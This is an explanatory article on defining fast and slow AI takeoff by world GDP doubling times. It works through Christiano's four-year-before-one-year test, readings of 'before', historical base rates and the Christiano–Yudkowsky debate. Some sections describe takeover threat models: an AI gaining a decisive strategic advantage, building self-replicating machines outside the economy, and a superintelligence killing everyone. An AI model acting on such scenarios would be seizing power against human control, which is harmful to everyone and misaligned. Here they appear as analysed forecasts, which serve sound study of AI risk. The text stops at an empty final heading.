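# Fast and slow AI takeoff defined by GDP doubling times

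## The definition by GDP doubling times and where it comes from

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and how much will change during it. The answer affects, for example, whether governments and AI developers will have years of experience with powerful but limited systems before they face far stronger ones. Those stronger systems are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do practically all the cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people at practically all of that work.

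One early definition of takeoff speed used the takeoff's length in calendar time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), thought these classes roughly matched common usage, but noted that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Timing a takeoff requires deciding when it starts and when it ends. If one observer dates human-level AI to a system that passes most professional exams, and another to a system that can run a company, they can report very different takeoff lengths for the same events.

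Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed measuring takeoff by world output instead in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". World output, also called gross world product or world GDP, is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists already estimate it, so people can use it without first agreeing on what counts as intelligence. Christiano expected very powerful AI to make output grow much faster, and he considered this growth a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage.

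The disagreement about takeoff speed predates the definition by GDP doubling times. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual change against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who expected much more abrupt change. Christiano's essay revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano favored the gradual view because he thought weaker AI would already be very useful before the strongest AI arrived. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, he recalled that he had still given a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote the essay.

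### The wording and its general form

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in size over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added that we would similarly see "an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." In a fast takeoff, output doubles within one year without ever having doubled within four years before.

The "etc." makes the test a family of tests with a fixed ratio. For any length of time *n*, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within an interval of length 4*n* before the start of the first interval of length *n* in which it doubles. Otherwise, takeoff is fast. Setting *n* to one year gives Christiano's main wording, the 12/48-month version, and setting it to two years gives his eight-year and two-year pair. Setting *n* to half a year gives a 6/24-month version, in which takeoff is fast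 if output doubles in six months before it has ever doubled in 24. This version uses Christiano's ratio, but his own examples use longer intervals.

A ratio of four means that even a very rapid acceleration can count as slow takeoff. If each doubling of an economy takes half as long as the one before, the doublings might take eight years, then four, then two, then one. That acceleration would be extreme by any historical standard, but it counts as slow at every interval because each doubling follows one that took only twice as long. In an economy whose growth only ever speeds up, takeoff is fast when the doubling time falls by more than a factor of four between one doubling and the next.

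Doubling times can be converted to growth rates, which are more familiar. If output grows at a constant annual rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Ordinary growth, before any takeoff |
| 8 years | 9% | Longer interval when *n* is two years |
| 4 years | 19% | Longer interval when *n* is one year |
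| 24 months | 41% | Longer interval when *n* is half a year |
| 12 months | 100% | Shorter interval when *n* is one year |
| 6 months | 300% | Shorter interval when *n* is half a year |

In the last row, a doubling time of six months means annual growth of 300%, because the economy doubles twice in a year and ends it at four times its starting size.

Economics textbooks teach a shortcut for these conversions. *The Rule of 70*, a chapter in an open textbook, derives it by taking logarithms of the equation above, which gives *T* × ln(1 + *g*) = ln 2, or about 0.7. For small rates ln(1 + *g*) is close to *g*, so the doubling time is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. The shortcut works well for 3% growth, where it gives 23 years, but is inaccurate at the speeds that matter for takeoff. For 100% growth it gives about eight months instead of twelve, and for 300% growth less than three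 months instead of six.

### Two invented paths

The table below shows two made-up economies over eight years. Both start with an output of 100, and the output columns give the level at the end of each year.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 14% | 128 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 154 | 4% | 114 |
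| 5 | 28% | 197 | 5% | 119 |
| 6 | 40% | 275 | 7% | 128 |
| 7 | 60% | 441 | 10% | 140 |
| 8 | 110% | 925 | 300% | 562 |

On Path A, output more than doubles in four years, from 112 at the end of year 2 to 275 at the end of year 6. It does not double within a single calendar year until year 8, so Path A is a slow takeoff.

On Path B, output also first doubles within a calendar year in year 8, when it quadruples. Over the previous four years it rises only 29%, from 109 to 140, and no earlier four-year stretch comes closer to a doubling, so Path B is a fast takeoff. Growth does pick up beforehand, from 3% to 10%, and people living through it would probably notice. A takeoff with this kind of warning still counts as fast if output doesn't double over any four-year period before the first one-year doubling.

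Under the definition, the one-year interval can begin on any day, not just 1 January. If growth is steady within each year, the first one-year doubling begins during year 7 on both paths, which doesn't change whether either path counts as fast or slow.

### When the longer doubling has to finish

The word "before" in Christiano's sentence has more than one reading, and the choice largely determines whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. On the AI Impacts page, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the strict reading, in which the longer doubling must be complete before the shorter one *begins*.

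On a looser reading, the four-year doubling only has to finish before the one-year doubling finishes. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles over 2040 at a constant growth rate. If output is 100 at the start of 2037, it reaches about 109 by the start of 2040, 200 in mid-November and about 219 by the end of that year. Output has then doubled in a little under four years, between January 2037 and November 2040, some weeks before the one-year doubling finishes. The looser reading therefore makes this a slow takeoff, even though it is about as sudden as an economic takeoff can be while still taking a year.

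If output grows at all in the three years before a one-year doubling, a four-year interval that includes most of the doubling year can also show a doubling and end slightly sooner. Every growing economy would then count as slow, and the test would not distinguish slow takeoff from fast. The strict reading prevents this by requiring the four-year interval to end before the one-year doubling begins. In the example, the four-year interval has to end by the start of 2040, and output grew by less than 13% over the four years to that date.

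The longer doubling does not have to come *immediately* before the shorter one. This mattered when AI Impacts applied the general form to the past, to see whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, so *n* is 300 years and the longer interval is 1,200. Output did not double in the 1,200 years just before 1300, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. The growth after 1300 was therefore not technically a fast takeoff, though AI Impacts described it as a case of briefly accelerating growth.

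The same search turned up two apparent fast takeoffs, both ancient. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. This second period appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. AI Impacts used estimates from Wikipedia, most of them by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and called the records for the second case fairly sparse. Figures for prehistoric output are reconstructions at best, so these cases are more useful for illustrating the test over very long intervals than for estimating how often fast takeoffs happen.

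### The outcome that is neither slow nor fast

World output might never double within the short interval of one year. Growth could stay near 3%, rise to 10% and settle there, or even reach 20% and stop, in which case output would double in four years but never in one. Christiano's wording compares an earlier doubling with a later one, and in all these futures the later doubling never happens. It is then sensible to say that neither a fast nor a slow takeoff has occurred at that interval.

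Leaving this outcome out makes forecasts hard to interpret. Metaculus is a website where users assign probabilities to future events. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) adopted Christiano's wording a month after his essay. In 2025, just over 220 forecasters put the chance of "yes" at 57%. The version with eight-year and two-year doublings, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61% with only 45 forecasters. Both numbers look like a modest lean towards slow takeoff.

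WilliamKiely (2020) asked a simpler question on the same site, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, and 92 forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2050 at 43%. A one-year doubling normally sits inside a four-year interval in which output also doubles, unless output shrinks in the surrounding years, so the 43% has to cover both slow and fast takeoffs before 2050. The 57% from the first question cannot be the chance of a slow takeoff by that date, because it is larger than the chance of any takeoff. The first group may have assumed that a one-year doubling will come eventually, or the two groups may disagree. Either way, treating the 57% for "slow" as implying 43% for "fast" probably overstates the chance of a fast takeoff, possibly by a lot.

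How some scenarios are classified depends on what counts as output. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds and remakes the world. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that consuming the solar system over a few days counts as doubling world output. With that proviso, his scenario is a fast takeoff. But if output means goods and services that people buy, it never doubles in a year, because nobody is left to buy anything, and the scenario is oddly grouped with futures in which growth stays ordinary.

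Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. (Growth of 3,000% a year means a doubling about every two and a half months.) Yudkowsky replied that the economy never grows by 3,000% a year in his scenario. The doubling test can classify his view, but only by describing it in terms he would not choose.

### Why "slow" does not mean "later"

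The test depends on the order of two events, not their dates, so Path A is a slow takeoff whether year 1 is 2030 or 2080. AI forecasters usually separate the speed of takeoff from the arrival date, which they call "timelines". Someone with short or long timelines can expect either a slow or a fast takeoff.

A slow takeoff is still fast by everyday standards. On Path A, growth climbs from 8% a year to 110% in six years. Bostrom reserved "slow" for changes lasting decades or centuries, so a six-year transition would fall into his moderate class.

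Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In the invented example, output on Path A is more than three times output on Path B at the end of year 7, because AI has been adding to Path A's economy for years and has barely begun adding to Path B's. This result depends on the table's assumption that both economies first double within a calendar year in year 8. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of assumption. He argued that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed and depends on what one believes about how AI improves. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that date to be further off, so they expect AI's large effects to come later, measured from today. On the graph he thought correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later.

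The two claims are compatible. For a given arrival date of superintelligence, a slow takeoff means the economic effects come earlier. But people who expect a slow takeoff may still expect both the economic effects and superintelligence to come later than people who expect a fast takeoff do.

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, criticised the word "slow" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He had long understood "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. He thought Christiano had popularised the term while happening to hold two separate views, that AI would arrive later and that it would arrive more smoothly, and that readers had conflated them. Arnold weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because people would use AI to develop better AI from early on, instead of not seriously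 doing so until near the end, and progress would therefore feed on itself for longer. He also worried that policymakers new to the subject would predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that they had plenty of time.

Arnold preferred "smooth" and "sharp". He was also content with "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history in the field, and he would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" if he had thought people would put up with such long words. His warning about misreading is credible because he had made the mistake himself. But the replacements have problems too. Many people already use "smooth" to describe how regularly AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power, and that regularity could continue up to a fast takeoff in the economic sense. Path B doesn't need a sudden jump in technology, since a long delay in putting AI to use, followed by a rush,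 might also produce it.

Writers who keep the terms "fast" and "slow" do not all measure the same thing. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* returns to calendar time, measuring from when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could take over the rest. One reader who replied to Arnold understood the words differently from him, and thought "fast" naturally describes the slope of a curve. This reader suggested naming the prediction outright, with something like "slow doubling before faster doubling".

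## The case that growth speeds up in steps

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mostly because of how people develop technology, and his prediction about GDP follows from that. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that summarises his longer essay, bases the case on two claims, that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". If both claims hold, someone will build a system somewhat weaker than AGI before anyone builds AGI, and the weaker system will already have transformed the economy by the time AGI arrives.

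### Why weaker AI would come first, and why it would matter

Before people can build a machine, they can usually build a worse version with less money, fewer ideas and less computing power. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano applies this to AI and adds the strong claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would produce growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

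If a developer can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, Christiano thinks it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. A leap straight from an ordinary economy to AGI would mean that investors had missed this opportunity, but he expects them to see AGI coming and spend heavily on it. He also expects heavy spending to make progress more regular, because large improvements are harder to find in fields where many people have already looked.

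The argument depends mostly on the claim about impact. Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a design with 95% of the final technology should have even 10% of the final effect. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he points out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a precursor that almost did so one hour earlier, and that previous nuclear experiments had produced little net power.

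Yudkowsky's examples of Bitcoin and Amazon are weaker than his example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. He points out that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. But world output is the total production of all firms, so one firm's sudden lead over its rivals need not show up in it, and Yudkowsky allows that whole industries sometimes earn money on the way to a breakthrough. AlphaGo, by his account, broke the trend in Go performance with very little innovation over earlier AI. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating such breaks. He expected a plot of players' ratings against time or research spending to show a fairly regular curve, after allowing for the change from single programmers to a large DeepMind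 team, though he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail.

Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern. He writes that he would be "pretty persuaded" of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would bring a sudden jump. This is a reasonable standard. A physicist in 1940 could have given a specific reason to expect the jump, since a nuclear chain reaction releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. Nobody has an equally specific account of the last step to AGI.

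The doubling test also requires the weaker AI to arrive early. A precursor that exists for only six months cannot produce a four-year doubling, however useful it is. Christiano's argument therefore depends on a long chain of precursors, each a little weaker than the next and with a slightly smaller effect on the economy. If training costs halve for each six months back in time, as in his example, the AI of four years earlier cost 1/256 of $X. Output would have to grow by an average of 19% a year from that point to double in four years. It is much harder to judge whether a system that much cheaper could start such growth than whether it would exist.

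### Other proposed sources of a sudden jump

Christiano reviewed several reasons people give for expecting a fast takeoff and answered most of them by describing an intermediate stage. Yudkowsky replied to each.

| Proposed source of the jump | Christiano's reply | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|---|
| One key insight makes AGI work | This seems uncommon in the history of technology, and AI has depended relatively little on key insights | Fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 are examples |
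| Above some threshold, AI can learn to do anything | Developers will cross the threshold early, with systems that are still weak | This is plausible, but years need not pass between that point and a very dangerous system |
| AI improves itself | AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it | Feedback loops can change their behaviour abruptly after a tiny change in one quantity |
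| Powerful AI spreads through the economy faster than weak AI | AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread | Much of the delay comes from regulation and slow adoption |
| AI replaces the last human in a process | By then people will still be improving output modestly, so removing them releases no sharp bottleneck | Cars did not replace horses this way, and AI did not replace people at Go this way |

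Yudkowsky again uses a nuclear reactor in his objection about feedback loops. In a chain reaction, each neutron causes some average number of new neutrons. If that number is 0.999, then after 10,000 rounds about one neutron remains for every 22,000 at the start. If it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A reactor that works can therefore be almost identical in design to one that is useless. If self-improvement works like this, AI that is mediocre at it could come a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

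Christiano answered by looking at the whole research system, people and AI together. At some point AI will make the entire field of AI research twice as productive. He thinks AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and sees no reason for it to be doubling its abilities every ten seconds by then. He suggested that after research speed first doubles, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

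The reply makes a jump from nothing to runaway growth less plausible, but it does not by itself imply a slow takeoff. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take only one year. Bottlenecks would stop the doublings at some point, and Christiano offered these numbers as an offhand illustration. Even so, a takeoff on that schedule would be slow only if AI had been raising output rapidly for years before it first doubled the speed of AI research.

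But he considers a hard takeoff very likely if people at first refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing. His forecast therefore depends on people using AI roughly as it becomes useful.

### What the world would look like before superintelligence

Christiano expects people to have to deal with AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". By his account, believers in fast takeoff instead expect a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

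The arithmetic of the doubling test gives some idea of how much change would come first. If takeoff is slow at every interval and growth only ever speeds up, each doubling must take at least a quarter as long as the one before. The most abrupt path that fits the rule then looks like this:

| Doubling | Time taken | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 23 years | 3% |
| Next | 5.75 years | 13% |
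| Next | 1.4 years | 62% |
| Next | Just over 4 months | Almost 600% |

Even on this path, the economy would grow extraordinarily fast for about seven years, quadrupling in size, before output began doubling in months. Single countries catching up with richer ones have grown 13% a year, but the world as a whole never has, so governments and companies would have several years of clear evidence that something unusual was happening.

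Christiano thinks an AI that is to AGI what a chimpanzee is to a human would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018. But he expects that by the time anyone can build one, others will have systems nearly as good, so it may give its owner only a modest military lead. People who accept his view therefore tend to worry less about one project seizing control and more about competition among many.

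In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes how preparing for a slow takeoff differs from preparing for a fast one. In a slow takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, so it makes sense to build the capacity to influence policy. In a fast takeoff, one developer may control the outcome, and researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand because they will have no chance to learn by trial and error.

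A visibly changing world may still respond badly. Yudkowsky doubted Christiano's remark that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by then. He pointed to Covid, when regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Christiano meant something more measurable than public alarm. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, and huge expansions of chip manufacturing. He put worldwide spending at the time at roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and guessed that he was betting on something more like trillions.

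### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers the analogy to human evolution the best argument for fast takeoff. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and are separated by only a few million years, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If AI development resembles this history, a system comparable to a chimpanzee will have little economic use, and a modest improvement will make it comparable to a human. AI would then skip the useful intermediate stage that a slow takeoff requires.

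Alexander notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second transformed the planet. He also compares timescales. If the history of animal intelligence began 500 million years ago, the roughly seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are 1.4% of it. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. An AI at chimpanzee level probably could not double GDP, so going from there to human level in a year would mean a fast takeoff. The comparison is forced, as Alexander says, because nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

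Christiano replies that natural selection favours whatever helps an individual animal leave descendants, whether or not it is useful for anything else. It did not select chimpanzees for doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both may have existed without being favoured. He adds that selection would not have prepared chimpanzees for science even if science would eventually have helped them survive, and that the advantage groups of humans have over groups of chimpanzees is almost an accidental by-product of benefits to individuals.

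AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness from the start. Alexander illustrates the difference with a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Sales can jump this much only because the company ignored an obvious improvement for so long, and an AI developer that wants revenue should not overlook similar improvements.

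Christiano also put the reply in terms of probability. His story about selection would explain the human leap even if intelligence improved smoothly, like an ordinary technology. The more plausible that story was to begin with, the less the leap can count as evidence that intelligence is special. Suppose someone starts with a 25% chance that intelligence comes in leaps, or odds of 1 to 3. If the story had a 50% chance of being true in a world of smooth progress, the human example can at most double those odds to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. If the story had only a 10% chance, the example can raise the odds at most tenfold, to 10 to 3, or a 77% chance.

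These figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Christiano thinks his story is by far the simplest explanation of the leap. Yudkowsky replied that theories created to explain away the few facts against a view often do not deserve a high prior probability.

Yudkowsky's main rejoinder is that a small change to a mind can make it capable in many fields at once, whether or not anyone was aiming for that result. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection, which works by adding genes, did not add very many between the common ancestor and humans. It selected brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but those brains could later design nuclear power plants. An AI developer might come across a similar change before less general systems have had time to spread through the economy.

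He accepted part of Christiano's reply. He agreed that because people are deliberately trying to make AI general, its path should look at least somewhat different from evolution's. He also thought the AI of 2021 had a shallow kind of generality, because training on enormous datasets let it cover more subjects than an animal of comparable depth could. But he objected that Christiano had shown only that AI might improve smoothly, then treated smooth improvement as the default. A slow takeoff requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not so general that more computing power soon makes it a superintelligence.

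Christiano's reply shows that the chimpanzee example doesn't settle the question, and Alexander came away convinced that the example should get little weight. Yudkowsky's response is also sound, because the human brain proves that broadly general minds exist and that evolution reached one by a short route. But neither point establishes how many years would separate an economically important AI from a superintelligence, and the doubling test depends on that number.

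### Ngo's assessment

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two questions: whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He gave "yes" a 50% chance on the first question and 30% on the second. If Christiano's reply needs both answers to be yes, and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding in full.

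Ngo focused on culture because science depends on learning from others. He thought chimpanzees had good memories and social skills but lacked language, teaching and accurate imitation, and he considered three explanations:

- **Culture may be of little use until an animal is already capable in other ways (40%).** Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that the value of culture rises very steeply with the accuracy of copying.
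- **Evolution may have overlooked a useful change (45%).** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear, so selection acting on individuals may have been slow to favour it. This explanation fits Christiano's reply best.
- **Cultural skills may be complicated, and may build on other abilities (15%).** An AI that already had those abilities might then gain the cultural skills quickly.

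Smooth improvement in a skill can produce a sharp rise in its usefulness, as in the copying example. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability *p*, the technique passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A developer could select for usefulness throughout and still see little benefit until accuracy was high. Ngo treated this as an intuition backed by simulations. It applies more clearly to one long chain of learning than to an economy where some techniques are easier to copy than others.

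His low figure for human developers rests partly on their record, such as AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also argued that modern AI differs from most technologies because people specify only its general design, and automated training determines the rest. Developers may therefore miss important improvements because they don't understand what happens inside their systems, or they may know what ability they want but not how to train for it. If a new idea helps more when computing power is plentiful, a late discovery could produce a larger jump than an early one.

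Thirty percent seems too demanding a standard for judging Christiano's reply, though. For growth to speed up in steps, developers need to find only enough of the simple and powerful improvements that no single remaining one takes the economy from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling. Selecting for usefulness is also a much weaker requirement than being good at finding improvements, and companies selling AI do select for it.

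Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He called Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and noted that his own estimates were speculative and covered a small proportion of the relevant considerations. He also thought both sides held unusual views, since even Christiano's slow takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. He wanted more work comparing both with Hanson's view that AGI would merely move the economy to a higher but steady rate of growth.

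### What the history of world output can show

Christiano's claim about impact relies on a general pattern in which large effects follow smaller ones. AI Impacts searched the history of world output and found only two exceptions, the apparent fast takeoffs of 10,000 to 4000 BC and 4000 to 3000 BC.

So the record contains no fast takeoff in the last five thousand years, including during the Industrial Revolution. Alexander makes a similar point with a graph of British GDP, on which industrialisation appears as part of a smooth curve. Someone who knew only this history would expect a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

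The prehistoric estimates are too weak to add much precision. AI Impacts had so few figures for the period before 10,000 BC that it extrapolated. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, so at a steady pace the doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. That is well over the 24,000 years the test allows, and the true time would be longer still if growth had been speeding up. But estimates of output for this period depend largely on guesses about population and output per person. In a footnote dated 13 May 2020, AI Impacts also warned that the spreadsheet behind the search was "temporarily wrong", and it left the warning in place when it updated its findings that September.

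Even with perfect data, the base rate of fast takeoffs would depend on what one counts. Fast takeoffs look rare if one counts doublings, with only two exceptions in all of history, but the doublings are not independent trials because they all belong to one economy. The two exceptions are also consecutive and may both reflect the spread of farming, which began around 9000 BC. If one instead counts large changes in the way people produce things, there are only two, agriculture and industry, and agriculture appears to coincide with a fast takeoff. Two cases are weak evidence about whether a third such change would bring a fast takeoff.

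Industrialization was revolutionary but did not make output jump, so a revolutionary technology need not do so. The historical record cannot show that AI will behave the same way, because world output has never doubled in anything close to four years, and no earlier technology could take over the work of inventing its successors.

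## The case that AI becomes decisive before GDP moves

Christiano's forecast requires that weaker AI arrive before AGI, and that people use it widely enough to double world output in four years before a stronger system takes control of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this, predicting that GDP growth will stay near its usual rate until a sudden end. Daniel Kokotajlo objects that forecasters should instead be predicting when people lose the ability to steer events, which he thinks may happen years before or after growth accelerates.

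### Why growth would stay near its trend

Yudkowsky expects useful AI to exist before AI becomes decisive, but he doubts it will spread far through the economy. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, one of his main examples was vaccines. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because nearly all the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. Flawless machine translation would leave immigration rules and trade barriers in place. An AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that already stop people from building them. He thought governments could double GDP without any AI by opening borders and permitting more housing, and he took their refusal as a sign of how they would treat AI.

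His other reason is that world GDP adds up a vast number of products, most of which pass through several stages of production. When one stage becomes much cheaper, the others hold back the total. He returned to this a week later in a follow-up discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. If making computing hardware accounted for 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, as he supposed there, world output would rise by only 7.5%. The industry would have to grow 41-fold to double world output by itself.

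Neither obstacle would restrain an AI that didn't need customers, suppliers or permits. Yudkowsky expects the first AI past some threshold to start its own economy, for example by building self-replicating machines at the molecular scale. The AI that crosses this threshold might be the first whose design keeps getting more capable as developers add computing power, or the first whose improvements to itself lead to further improvements. He suggested that the company that owned such a system could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

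### Why he accepts the prediction but not the test

By the doubling test, Yudkowsky is a confident believer in fast takeoff, provided that remaking the solar system counts as output. He called the absence of an earlier four-year doubling "massively overdetermined", meaning that several reasons would each be enough to rule it out. Such a doubling would require an AI within a narrow range of generality. The AI might take a year to spread and four more to double output, and the doubling would also require that nobody could build a better one in those five years. He could not picture such an AI and complained that nobody had described one to him.

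He objects to the test partly because its answer would not change his view of the danger. In a scenario he invented, a group uses a persuasive language model on Twitter to win support for open borders and housebuilding in a few rich countries, and world output doubles in four years. This meets the economic condition for a slow takeoff, but developers then build an AGI that kills everyone. He also thinks the test presupposes that AI becomes powerful through GDP, whereas he sees little connection between the two until the end. He told Christiano that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him.

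The story shows that a slow takeoff can be dangerous, but Christiano never claimed that slow takeoffs are safe. It gives less support to the claim that the distinction between slow and fast takeoff is useless. Four years of rapid growth would at least give governments and researchers experience with powerful AI. Yudkowsky discounts this because of a separate belief that they would waste the time.

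### The conditions a slow takeoff must meet

Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the 2021 discussion, turned Yudkowsky's doubts into an explicit list, and Yudkowsky endorsed it. On this account a slow takeoff needs all of the following:

- Developers can build AI capable of doubling the economy before the world ends.
- That AI does not speed up research enough to produce superintelligence in under four years.
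- Superintelligence does not arrive within those four years for some other reason.
- Researchers choose to develop the economically useful technology in time.
- Businesses pursue large gains in a wide variety of industries.
- Regulators let them.

Bensinger added that the first groups to have the technology might prefer further research to transforming the economy.

Several of the six requirements probably depend on the same facts, which makes all six more likely to hold than if they were independent. If AI improves gradually, for instance, businesses have longer to exploit it and superintelligence is less likely to interrupt them. With an 80% chance for each requirement, all six would hold only 26% of the time if they were independent, but 80% of the time if they always held or failed together. Bensinger anticipated part of this argument, acknowledging that several requirements could be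 met at once by assuming that institutions work well or that AI improves smoothly. But he said Yudkowsky would consider such assumptions unsupported, or contradicted by experience so far.

The list also supports fast takeoff less than it seems to. Bensinger's first requirement, that output double within a year at some point, applies to fast takeoff too. If regulators permanently block AI everywhere, the outcome is neither fast nor slow. Yudkowsky's own scenario also needs several conditions to hold together: there must be a sharp threshold, systems below it must add little to output, and a system above it must be able to act on the physical world without much help from the economy.

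### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that he expects AI to raise output first in factories, robots, solar panels, power lines, mining equipment, semiconductors and the other things that go into data centres, so housing and medicine are the wrong industries to watch. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky pointed out that developed countries all reject open borders without having agreed to do so. Immigration may be a poor guide, though, because voters usually care more about who moves to their country than about how a factory makes solar panels. They might come to care about the factory if automation put many of them out of work.

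Cotra made a similar point about industries that regulators mostly leave alone and customers never see, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips, and programmers had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Yudkowsky thought the gains from dividing work among chips better would soon run out. He took better versions of Codex more seriously because they could be useful in many more places. He suspected that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world GDP much, but thought he could easily be wrong.

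Christiano also questioned the threshold. He guessed that the time an AI would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help roughly halves each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so on that trend an AI that needs two hours would appear about 13 years after one that needs two years. The slower AI would have finished long before then. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. In Cotra's summary, Yudkowsky expects the time required to drop from infinity straight to something short, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

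Christiano argued that if a prototype could end the world out of nowhere, people should also see products worth $100 billion a year come out of nowhere. Yudkowsky's view of regulation explains why such products might not appear, but it also leaves him with few predictions that anyone could check in advance. The two considered a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the world ended. The bet was awkward because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Christiano thought such growth was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like Christiano's scenario, although his view did not rule it out.

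Christiano accepted one version of fast takeoff as possible, calling it "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". In this version, AI becomes able to replace human researchers completely before earlier AI has had any effect on the physical economy. AI software might then improve much faster than anyone could build factories, and nearly all the physical effects would come afterwards.

### Forecasting the point of no return

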